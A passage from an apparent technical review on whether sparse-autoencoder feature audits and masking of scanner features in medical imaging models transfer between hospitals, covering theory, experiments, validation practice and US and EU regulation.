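Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, the number of training patients required is

$$m \approx \frac{d + k \ln n}{\epsilon}$$

where $d$ measures how flexible the rules are. A large dictionary costs little, because $n$ appears only inside a logarithm. With $k=20$, the term $k \ln n$ rises from 133 for 768 features to 165 for 3,840.

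The theorem has to include the features used by both the learned rule and the correct one. Suppose a tumour feature gives the right answer for every patient, and a scanner feature is inactive on every training image. A rule could follow the tumour feature when the scanner feature is inactive and give the opposite answer when it is active. This rule fits the training data perfectly but is wrong for every patient at a hospital where the scanner feature is always active. Masking the scanner feature makes such a rule impossible.

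The distributions don't have to match exactly. If no combination of the features in $A$ is more than five times as common at the new hospital as at the original one, about five times as many training patients are enough. But there is no guarantee if a combination that is common at the new hospital never occurred at the original one.

These conditions are hard to meet in medicine. The distribution of disease features changes with the patient mix. The theorem assumes that the correct rule is the same everywhere, but the rule changes when hospitals have different coding habits. A new scanner could also make the tumour feature fire half as strongly, and masking other features would not correct that.

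No rule perfectly predicts outcomes such as relapse. For such outcomes, Aaronson and colleagues prove that if the distributions match, the error at the new hospital is at most about $\text{opt} + \lambda$. Here $\text{opt}$ is the lowest possible error at the original hospital, and $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of errors at the two hospitals that any single rule can achieve. If the best rule is wrong for 25% of patients at each hospital, the limit is 25% + 50% = 75%, which is worse than guessing.

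The theorem also gives no reason to prefer SAE features over plain embeddings. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few features. An ordinary linear predictor depends on only one direction in the embedding, so it is already as simple as possible in this sense. To offer an advantage under the theorem, SAE features would have to help the predictor avoid directions that differ between hospitals.

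An experiment with census data illustrates the point. Aaronson and colleagues trained predictors on Californians to tell whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. They varied a penalty that controls how many of the 711 available features a predictor uses. The table gives their balanced accuracy:

| Average number of features used | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
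| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Once the predictors used about 100 features, they began to include some whose distributions differed more between the states. Cutting the number of features from 102 to eight lowered both scores but left the gap between the states at about 0.7 points. Sparsity therefore seems to have helped by keeping out those features, and using even fewer features brought no further benefit.

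### Masking scanner features in prostate tissue

Witte and colleagues tested the idea on prostate tissue from a single collection in Hamburg. They first trained the dictionary on images of the same samples from two scanners, one made by Aperio and the other by 3DHistech. They then averaged each feature's activation over each sample.

They then trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from these averages. A feature with a large positive weight made the classifier more likely to predict 3DHistech. They ranked the features by weight, set the highest ones to zero, and trained a second linear classifier on only Aperio images to predict relapse within five years.

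The test included four variants that neither the dictionary nor the classifiers had met in training. One used tissue from another region of the prostate, and the others used thin slices, thick slices or a much longer stain. The table gives average AUCs over five training runs, as percentages, so 50 is guessing:

| Test images | Plain embeddings | All SAE features | 256 features masked | 3,500 features masked |
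|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio scanner | 68.20 | 69.20 | 69.39 | 69.23 |
| 3DHistech scanner | 68.58 | 69.44 | 69.75 | 69.13 |
| Another region of the prostate | 65.38 | 65.53 | 65.83 | 67.74 |
| Thin slices (1 µm instead of 2.5) | 60.48 | 57.78 | 57.80 | 58.63 |
| Thick slices (10 µm) | 58.17 | 58.40 | 58.44 | 59.62 |
| Long stain (40 and 10 minutes for the two dyes, instead of 4 and 1⅓) | 61.67 | 61.79 | 62.04 | 62.67 |
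| Average of the four unseen variants | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

Masking 3,500 of the 3,840 SAE features gave the best average on the unseen variants, 0.74 points above plain embeddings. Using all the features, or masking only 256, gave a lower average than plain embeddings. On thin slices, every SAE version did worse than plain embeddings.

The plain predictor, trained only on Aperio images, scored slightly higher on 3DHistech images, so changing the scanner didn't hurt performance. The large losses occurred on thin, thick and heavily stained slices, all of which Witte and colleagues scanned on the Aperio machine. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether masking restores performance lost by changing scanners.

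Most of the average gain comes from the variant with tissue from another region, which has the same scanner, thickness and stain as the training images. On the three variants with a different laboratory procedure, the average rose only from 60.11 to 60.31.

The gain is also smaller than the variation in the plain predictor's scores from one training run to another. With plain embeddings, scores on an unseen variant typically varied by almost 1 point between runs, compared with about 0.12 points with 3,500 features masked. Witte and colleagues report a larger spread, 3.64 points around the average of 62.16, but that mostly reflects differences between the variants.

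Repeated runs also use the same patients, so they don't capture the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. The thin, thick and long-stain variants each have only about 290 test images. If 30% of these patients relapsed, each AUC would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. Comparing predictors on the same patients cancels some of this error, but probably not enough to make a difference of 0.2 points meaningful.

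A hospital would also have had trouble knowing to mask 3,500 features, because scores on validation images from the two training scanners were best with 256 masked. The advantage of masking 3,500 appeared only on the unseen variants, and scores there did not rise steadily as more features were masked. With 1,024 masked, the average was 60.20, lower than with none masked.

### What the masked features represented

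Many of the "scanner" features responded to tissue. Witte and colleagues looked at the images that activated the highest-ranked features and found that these features often fired on similar or identical regions on both scanners, and some also fired on the background. A feature might respond to a gland with a strength of, say, 2 on one scanner and 2.3 on the other. That difference helps identify the scanner, but masking the feature also removes information about the gland.

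Some evidence suggests that the dictionary separated information about relapse from information about the scanner. The features with the largest weights for relapse tended to have small weights for the scanner. Masking features chosen by their scanner weights also raised Witte and colleagues' version of the robustness index, while masking the same number at random made little difference until 1,024 features were masked.

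They report this random comparison only for the index, not for relapse prediction. A predictor with 340 features may do better on new data simply because it has fewer ways to fit chance patterns, so masking 3,500 random features might have produced some of the same gain.

The feature ranking offers another explanation. It first removes features that point towards 3DHistech, so the last 340 are those that point most strongly towards Aperio, the scanner that produced all four unseen variants. The remaining features may suit Aperio especially well instead of being independent of the scanner. In line with this, masking 3,500 features instead of 256 lowered the score on 3DHistech images by 0.62 points.

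### Letting an expert choose

A pathologist can instead choose which features to remove by looking at what activates them. Sun, van Midden and colleagues did this with ProtoMIL, a system described in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025). They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features on 7.7 million patches from two public collections, Camelyon16 (lymph nodes) and PANDA (prostate biopsies). Only 74 of the features ever fired, so they could examine every one with a pathologist.

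Five of the features represented artefacts. In the prostate model, three of the ten features that contributed most to the predictions had no diagnostic value, because they responded to out-of-focus areas and the edges of the tissue. Sun and colleagues set the artefact and irrelevant features to zero and retrained the system. The AUC fell slightly, from 0.918 to 0.913 on Camelyon16 and from 0.970 to 0.964 on PANDA. Accuracy rose from 0.907 to 0.926 on Camelyon16 and stayed at 0.916 on PANDA.

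Removing a shortcut can slightly lower the score even when the removal is sound, because a shortcut helps wherever it coincides with the diagnosis. The benefit of removing it should appear at a hospital where the two don't coincide, but Sun and colleagues tested the system only on the collections they had used for training.

Expert masking doesn't require images from a second scanner, and it keeps useful tissue features whose strength differs only slightly between scanners. But an expert can only remove features that look wrong, and a slight scanner effect inside a cell feature would be hard to see. Expert review is also much easier with 74 features than with the thousands in many other medical dictionaries.

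### SAE predictors on other kinds of new data

In Witte and colleagues' study, the predictor with all the SAE features beat plain embeddings on the training scanners but had a lower average on the unseen variants. SAE predictors have struggled with new data in language models too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B to answer yes-or-no questions about texts. On eight datasets, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them or altering names. Predictors that used selected SAE features often did worse on the changed texts than ordinary logistic regression on the full activity.

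One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature never fired on the French phrase.

They also tested whether irrelevant features explained the drop in AUC when the texts changed. For three of the datasets, a language model ranked the predictor's eight features by relevance, and the researchers removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on changed texts by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, while all eight seemed necessary on the third. These gains were much smaller than the original drop. Removing irrelevant features can't help much if the relevant ones stop working, as may have happened with Zafeiriou and colleagues' Hamamatsu scans, where the named tissue features contributed less.

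In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar problem when they trained predictors to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot. A plain linear predictor was almost perfect, even on new kinds of requests. Predictors that used a few SAE features could match it on familiar kinds of requests but did worse on new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

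The SAE's reconstruction lacked some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained one linear predictor on the original activity and another on the reconstruction. The second scored 0.002 lower on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on new ones. A hospital that compared the two predictors only on its own patients could therefore miss most of the loss.

The SAE did help the researchers find a shortcut. A feature that responded to question marks was among the most predictive, because only the harmless training examples contained questions. The researchers removed such differences from the data, which presumably helped the plain predictor too. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can also find shortcuts like this.

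Smith and colleagues had expected a predictor with few features to prefer real signs over shortcuts. They now suggest that a dictionary may represent both equally well. If so, limiting the number of features doesn't favour the real signs. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that this makes such experiments a poor test of SAEs, and that a fairer test is to let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a predictor may use, as Sun and colleagues did.

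Marks and colleagues had used this method to stop a predictor of people's professions from relying on gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words from the text later worked well too. Blur in a tissue image is harder to delete than a word, so the method might be more useful in pathology.

### Could a better dictionary help?

Some of these failures may occur because SAEs learn imperfect dictionaries of features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. A dictionary that misses most of the true features is unlikely to separate disease features cleanly from scanner features.

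Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much a better dictionary would help predictors handle unfamiliar combinations of artificial concepts. Predictors using SAE features did not consistently outperform those using the plain data. Accuracy was about 97% with the true dictionary, 92% with one learned by a slower, older method, and 83% for a plain linear predictor. The older method lost its advantage when there were thousands of concepts.

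These results support the basic idea of separating concepts but suggest that current SAEs separate them poorly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also note that SAEs have seemed less brittle in specialised fields such as pathology.

Some newer results are more favourable. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that adding masking to SAE training improved predictions on unfamiliar data and made shortcuts easier to remove, or at least no harder. Predictors with few features also gained about 2 percentage points on Pythia-160M. However, the masking is part of training the SAE and doesn't involve choosing scanner features to switch off.

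Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used an SAE to guide training as they adapted CLIP, a model of images and captions, to classify everyday photographs. They penalised changes that made an image activate features it had not activated before. The finished classifier doesn't use the SAE, so it doesn't lose the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

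On four collections of unusual or altered images, average accuracy was 64.6% with the SAE penalty and 59.1% after ordinary training. But accuracy was 64.5% with a simpler penalty on any large change to the embeddings, so the SAE added almost nothing. It may have helped more on wildlife photographs, where the score on new data was 38.1 with the SAE penalty and 34.7 with the simpler one, although the SAE result varied by 1.6 points between runs.

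Hospitals that adapt a foundation model to their own images may not be able to keep using its original feature dictionary. Morelli and colleagues also found that after ordinary training, the dictionary's reconstruction error was larger than the total variance of the embeddings, so its features could no longer describe the adapted model.

### When a scanner and a patient group go together

Because Witte and colleagues used matched images, their scanner classifier couldn't rely on differences between patients. Two hospitals with different scanners usually also have different patients, and a classifier trained to tell the hospitals apart may learn to recognise the disease.

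Suppose that aggressive tumours appear on 20% of the slides at a general hospital and 60% at a cancer centre. A disease feature fires on exactly these slides. A scanner feature fires on 20% of the slides at the general hospital and 80% at the cancer centre, regardless of the tissue. In a logistic regression that identifies the hospital, the weight of each feature is the logarithm of its odds ratio:

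$$w_{\text{scanner}} = \ln\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.2/0.8} = \ln 16 = 2.77$$

$$w_{\text{disease}} = \ln\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.2/0.8} = \ln 6 = 1.79$$

The disease feature has almost two thirds of the scanner feature's weight, even though the scanner doesn't affect it. Masking the features with the highest weights could remove both, and the relapse predictor would lose its best sign of an aggressive tumour. If both scanners had imaged the same slides, the disease feature would have fired equally often on each and had a weight of zero.

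Choosing slides so that aggressive tumours are equally common in both groups would also solve the problem in this example. In practice, the groups might still differ in age, treatment or other characteristics that nobody recorded.

If all the slides of aggressive tumours came from one scanner and all the remaining slides from another, no choice of slides could separate the scanner's effect from the tumour's. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the same problem with two concepts that always occur together in training. As with the chest drain labelled "pneumothorax", confusing one concept with the other becomes apparent only when one occurs without the other. An SAE may also learn a single feature for both.

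Rescanning the same slides reveals only differences that arise in the scanner, so it can't identify features that respond to slice thickness or staining. This may be why masking did not help with thin slices. Witte and colleagues' collection also contains thin, thick and heavily stained slices from the same tissue samples as the standard ones. Researchers could train a classifier to distinguish these slices and use it to look for features that respond to thickness and staining, while keeping the patients the same.

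## What an audit at one hospital shows about the next

Kim and colleagues propose PICASSO, their dictionary of tissue features, as a tool for auditing clinical models, and they list regulators among its possible users. They trained its 40,960 features on more than 120 million patches from 11,603 TCGA slides, covering 32 types of cancer. Hospitals may well want to reuse a dictionary this broad, so they would need to know which of its findings still hold elsewhere.

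### What PICASSO's audits found

The metastasis detector that Kim and colleagues audited was trained on CAMELYON16, a set of 400 lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals. Its most influential feature was labeled "large cancer cells." To check that label, they compared the feature with gene activity in 18,582 spots of tissue from lymph nodes with breast-cancer metastases. The feature correlated most strongly (0.49) with PIGR, a gene active in epithelial cells, which line glands and ducts. Healthy lymph nodes contain few such cells, so the correlation supports the label, although the tissue came from only four patients.

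PICASSO's training data did not include the Dutch slides, yet across several clinical tasks, predictors gave almost the same outputs on the rebuilt embeddings as on the originals. The audit therefore also provides some evidence that a fixed dictionary can work on slides from outside its training data.

Kim and colleagues also audited a model that predicts EGFR mutations in lung tumours. Its two most influential features responded to "hobnailing", in which tumour cells bulge into the openings of glands. Among 530 TCGA patients, the features' activations had correlations of 0.19 and 0.33 with the mutation.

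This result is less secure, because the dictionary, the predictor and the correlations all come from TCGA. The researchers split the data by patient rather than by hospital, which inflated many scores in Howard and colleagues' tests. Kim and colleagues say the link with hobnailing needs to be confirmed in independent groups of patients.

Finally, they built a shortcut into the training data to see whether PICASSO could undo its effect. They trained a tumour classifier on data in which tissue folds occurred with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds occurred with tumours. The classifier found 99.0% of tumours in new data with the original pattern, but only 61.2% when the pattern was reversed. Setting five features representing folds to zero raised the latter figure to 95.0% without retraining.

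The researchers had found the fold features using 2,000 patches they had sorted by hand into folded and clean. They knew what to look for, so the experiment shows that PICASSO can correct a known fault, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

### When an audit finds a shortcut

The finding that this classifier can mistake folded tumours for normal tissue is mostly about the classifier, whose weights stay the same when another hospital installs it. The finding should therefore carry over if the features keep both their effect on the output and their meaning. An unchanged classifier largely ensures the same effect, and the features keep their meaning if folds at the new hospital activate them too. The finding could fail to carry over if the foundation model represented another laboratory's folds differently, or if the developer had retrained the classifier.

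The amount of harm measured at one hospital doesn't apply to the next, because it depends on how often the features are active. Suppose a classifier finds 99% of tumours without folds and 61% of those with folds. If 5% of tumours at a hospital have folds, it will find 97% overall. If 40% have folds, it will find only 84%.

Auditors can also find shortcuts without a dictionary. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared only patients of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients by scanner and urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, so almost all of the network's performance could have come from information about the patient and the hospital's procedures. An ordinary test on new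 patients from the same hospitals would have shown only the AUC of 0.78.

### When an audit finds nothing

An auditor can conclude that a model doesn't use a shortcut only by ruling it out for every scan the model might be given, including scans unlike any in the audit. This requires stable activation, because a cue that was absent from the audit may be common at another hospital.

It also requires good reconstruction, because a predictor may use information that the dictionary leaves out. PICASSO accounts for a little over 80% of the variation in its foundation model's embeddings, and a scanner effect could be in the rest. The dictionary might also lack a separate feature for the cue.

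Statistics can limit the risk at the audited hospital. Suppose a feature was silent in all $n$ scans of an audit. If it fires on a share $p$ of that hospital's scans, the chance of seeing no firing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 independent scans, the limit is about 0.1%. If the scans instead came from 1,000 patients with three nearly identical scans each, the limit would be closer to 0.3%.

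The limit applies to one feature at a time, while an audit covers thousands. If 1,000 features each fired on 0.1% of scans, about 50 of them would never fire in a sample of 3,000 scans. Many features are rare in practice. Only about 10,000 of PICASSO's 40,960 features fire on more than 0.1% of patches.

None of this limits how often the feature could fire at another hospital. A feature that responds to one manufacturer's image compression could never fire in 3,000 scans at a hospital without that manufacturer's scanners, yet fire on every scan at a hospital that uses only those scanners. If no kind of scan were more than five times as common at the new hospital, the feature could fire on at most 0.5% of scans there. But nobody can check that assumption for kinds of scan missing from the audit.

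Auditing more hospitals helps with this problem, while auditing more scans at the same hospital doesn't solve it. By the same calculation, a shortcut that was absent from ten randomly chosen hospitals could still affect up to 26% of hospitals. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 hospitals. Researchers rarely choose hospitals at random, so even these limits are optimistic.

Finding a fault at one hospital is therefore stronger evidence about the next than finding none. A few missed tumours are enough to show that folds can mislead a classifier, but clean scans from one hospital, however many, can't show that scanner effects will be harmless at another.

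### Which features drive the score

Kim and colleagues ranked features with a method called integrated gradients. The method raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each feature changes the output along the way. The contributions sum to the difference between the output for the real image and the output with every feature set to zero. If the predictor is a weighted sum of the features, each feature's contribution is its weight times its activation.

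An average contribution therefore depends on the patients as well as the model. In this example, the predictor is the same at both hospitals:

| Feature | Weight | Average activation, first hospital | Average contribution | Average activation, second hospital | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cancer cells | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tissue fold | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.20 | −1.20 |

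An auditor at the first hospital would rank the fold feature far below the cancer-cell feature and might not examine it. At the second hospital, the fold feature's average contribution is twice as large. A ranking carries over only if activation is stable between hospitals, while the weights carry over as long as the effect of each unit of activation is stable. An audit is therefore more useful to other hospitals if it reports that effect alongside the average contribution.

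Kim and colleagues' slide-level models give each patch an attention weight, so the effect of one unit can depend on the rest of the slide.

A stable effect also doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues strengthened the features for lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in tumour images from 76 breast cancer patients, and a survival model then predicted lower risk. The same change would probably lower the predicted risk at any hospital. But strengthening a feature inside the model can't show whether more lymphocytes are associated with longer survival among a given hospital's patients.

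### Whether a model treats two patient groups alike

A conclusion that a model treats two groups alike is especially hard to carry over to another hospital, because the features have to keep their meaning, their associations with the outcome and their effect on the score in both groups. The difference between the groups in how often the features fire also has to stay the same.

Suppose a chest X-ray model has a feature that fires on images from portable machines and adds 0.5 to the log-odds of disease. At the first hospital, 30% of patients in each of two groups have portable X-rays, so the feature raises both groups' average scores equally. At the second hospital, the figures are 20% for one group and 70% for the other, perhaps because the latter more often arrives through the emergency department. The feature then creates an average log-odds gap of 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.25, which corresponds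 to 28% higher predicted odds of disease for the second group when patients are equally ill.

Conversely, an auditor who began at the second hospital would find a gap that doesn't exist at the first. The warning that the model responds to portable machines would hold at both hospitals, so it is more useful to pass on than the size of the gap.

### Should every hospital test again?

Some researchers have used similar reasoning to question how hospitals test the accuracy of clinical models. The usual final step is external validation, in which researchers test a model on patients from another place or period. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time.

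One example is a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the results implied that it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87 at a new hospital. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths could be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict over four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

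Predictions can also become less accurate while the AUC stays much the same. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%, yet the AUC showed no systematic decline. The strength of a feature's association could also drift without a clear drop in the AUC.

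Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, arguing that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. A hospital could begin with past records, then run the model in "silent mode", in which its predictions don't influence care. The researchers add that patients and care differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in all three, one would have to ask how.

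They also recommend using data from the silent period to fine-tune the model for the hospital. Epic announced something similar after criticism of its sepsis alarm. Fine-tuning could improve predictions but make feature audits harder to share, because each hospital would have a different model. Even the finding that folds mislead a classifier might no longer apply.

Local validation can also miss a model's reliance on local conditions. If fractures at one hospital usually come from the emergency department's scanner, a network that predicts fractures by recognising the scanner will pass every local test until the hospital moves or replaces that scanner. A test at another hospital, where the scanner and fractures don't coincide, would expose the problem. This is a good reason to add local tests to external validation rather than replace it. Van Calster and colleagues take roughly this position,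 calling for tests in many places, followed by a local study before a hospital starts using the model.

### The cost of local tests

Many hospitals don't have enough cases for a precise local test. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller of its two outcome groups. If a finding affects 1% of patients, a hospital that scans 5,000 patients a year would need three years to collect 150 cases, and it might replace its scanners in the meantime.

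An audit with few cases may be too imprecise to act on. If a model's true AUC is 0.80 and a hospital tests it on 20 patients with the disease and 1,000 without, the measured AUC could easily fall between 0.68 and 0.92. With 150 patients who have the disease, the range would shrink to about 0.76 to 0.84. Checking individual features is harder still, because a feature that fires on one scan in 1,000 would give an auditor only five examples in a year of 5,000 scans.

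A hospital can combine its own results with results from elsewhere. Suppose it tests the COVID-19 model on 20 patients who died and 1,000 who survived, and measures an AUC of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.07. Based on the earlier studies, the expected AUC is 0.77, with a standard deviation between hospitals of about 0.06. Weighting each figure by its precision gives an estimate of 0.74 and a range of about 0.65 to 0.83, narrower than either source gives alone. This is reasonable only if the hospital resembles those in the earlier studies.

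The same applies to feature dictionaries. Almost three quarters of Glyph's associations replicated at the community hospital, so a similar hospital would have reason to start with the existing dictionary and focus its own checks on the features that matter most to its patients. A hospital resembling the Mayo Clinic would have less reason to trust associations from the report dictionary.

Hospitals also have limited staff and money. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that among hospitals using machine learning, the share that checked the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%, and 58.1% monitored models after introducing them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that evaluation has to be local but cites evidence that well-resourced health systems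 evaluate their models more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. If safety depended entirely on local tests, patients at poorer hospitals would have the least protection.

### What researchers have argued since

More recent work is mostly about how much testing a particular hospital needs. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the tests to where a hospital will use the model and what could go wrong, instead of setting one minimum for everyone. A model for a single hospital might need local tests and a silent trial, while external validation matters more if other hospitals will use it. By this standard, a dictionary like PICASSO, which researchers offer for general use, needs external tests more than one that a hospital builds for itself.

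*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model, which learns what typical patients in a dataset look like, to measure how closely new patients resemble the original ones. It suggests grouping patients by this resemblance and using a predictor's performance in each group to decide when to recalibrate or retrain it. An auditor could likewise check whether a feature's label fails mainly for patients unlike the original ones. If it also failed for similar patients, the cause would be something other than patient mix.

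*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) proposes repeated checks of AI that detects lung nodules on CT scans, done alongside the scanner's routine physics tests. Hospitals already have staff and schedules for those tests, which could keep the extra cost down. But the paper warns that few hospitals will adopt a voluntary standard without pressure from regulators.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes how models can predict well from what clinicians have already done, a problem that repeated accuracy tests may miss. It cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays, in which models used only administrative data and records of the care team's actions. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, they predicted almost as well as published models with full records. A sepsis model could score well by relying on a doctor's earlier order for antibiotics or a blood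 culture. It would appear accurate at any hospital where doctors recognise sepsis early, but it would add little to their judgment.

A feature audit could help here, because a predictor that relied mainly on features for orders rather than the patient's condition would look suspicious even if it was very accurate. For the same reason, an audit can be worth repeating even at a hospital where accuracy hasn't changed.

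External validation is still uncommon in some areas, even as people debate whether it is enough. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) reviewed studies of models that combine several kinds of medical data. Only 12.3% of an earlier group of studies, and an estimated 6.4% of a later group, had both measured the uncertainty of the benefit and confirmed the benefit on external data.

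### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main American and European rules focus on how a medical AI system performs and do not require developers or hospitals to examine its internal features.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. In August 2025 it issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A manufacturer can describe planned software updates in such a plan and, once the FDA has authorised it, make those updates without a new application for each one.

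These plans cover changes to the software, so they do not apply when a hospital buys an unchanged model and uses it with different scanners, even though the hospital's data may make an earlier feature audit unreliable. An update authorised under a plan could also change the effect of every feature while the product keeps its name, so an auditor needs to record which version of the model the findings apply to.

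The FDA has also drafted broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the FDA expects developers to explain the model's architecture, validate its performance across representative populations and monitor it for drift after release. An explanation of the architecture describes how the network is built but reveals little about the features it has learned.

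This guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). The FDA had put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish if resources permit.

Laboratories also have professional standards to follow. According to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, the College of American Pathologists distinguishes verification, a technical test on selected data, from clinical validation, a test of the whole process on real specimens where the laboratory will use the system. The test data should reflect the laboratory's own patients, tissue preparation, stains and scanners. This is close to the local validation that Youssef and colleagues want, but the required results are measures of output, such as accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

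The European Union's AI Act generally treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for such products to 2 August 2028. The European Commission can limit some of these duties where medical device law already gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

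Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale by collecting and analysing data on their performance. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. An entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists the monitoring duty as applying since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies medical AI products as high-risk doesn't apply until 2028, so it is unclear what the duty requires of their makers before then.

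Many existing systems will be exempt even after that date. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Moving a system to a hospital with different patients and scanners doesn't end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

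## How to check a feature dictionary at a new hospital

A hospital can test a dictionary on its own patients before it relies on an audit from elsewhere. The table lists five checks, ordered roughly from least to most work. Researchers have tried each in some form, but no published study seems to have run all five on one dictionary at a new hospital.

| Check | What the hospital needs | What a failure suggests | Tried at a new hospital? |
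|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Unlabelled scans | The dictionary misses part of what the embeddings contain | Yes, by Holland and colleagues and Zafeiriou and colleagues |
| Activation rates and strengths | Unlabelled scans | The patients or the measurements differ | Partly, for a few features or for averages over many |
| Labels | Experts to read local cases | The label is misleading here | Yes, mostly with a language model as the reader |
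| Associations with outcomes | Diagnoses recorded over several years | The link with disease, or the coding, differs | Yes, by Holland and colleagues |
| Effect on the output | Access to the inside of the predictor | The predictor responds to the feature differently | Only for many features at once |

### What to compare the results with

Two groups of patients always differ a little, so a hospital needs a baseline for how much difference to expect when nothing important has changed. One way to get it is to randomly divide patients from the original hospital who were not in the training data into two halves and compare the halves. Repeating this many times shows how much the results vary by chance. The split has to be by patient, and each half should be as large as the new hospital's sample.

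In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to monitor two chest X-ray classifiers. They compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones, then shuffled all 400 into two random groups 999 times. If no shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one, the p-value was 1/1000.

A baseline that overlaps with the reference data can exaggerate a shift. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compared batches of 5,000 tissue patches from two new hospitals with 33,560 patches from three reference hospitals. The baseline batches were drawn from the same reference patches, so each overlapped with the set it was compared with. This probably made the baseline differences too small, which would inflate the roughly 25-fold shifts on two of the paper's measures.

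Comparing halves shows whether a difference is larger than expected by chance, but not whether the scanner or the patients caused it. For example, a feature might fire on 20 of 200 tissue samples at the original hospital and 32 of 200 at the new one. The new hospital may treat more patients with the finding the feature detects, or its scanner may trigger the feature. The difference could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07).

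Now suppose that a laboratory scans the same 200 samples on both machines and gets the same totals:

| | Fires on the new scanner | Silent on the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the old scanner | 18 | 2 |
| Silent on the old scanner | 14 | 166 |

Patient mix can't explain this difference, because the tissue is identical. If the scanner had no effect, the 16 samples on which the scanners disagree would split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so pairing also makes the evidence much stronger.

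An unpaired comparison can also hide a fault. If 10% of patients at the original hospital and 17% at the new one have a finding, but the new scanner makes the feature miss 40% of the patients who have it, the feature will fire on about 10% of patients at both hospitals.

Laboratories can rescan slides easily, as Witte and colleagues did. A second CT scan would expose a patient to more radiation, but a hospital can often process the raw data from one scan with two software settings. To compare two CT machines, it would usually have to use different patients matched by age, diagnosis and reason for the scan, and those patients may still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

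### Checks without expert readers

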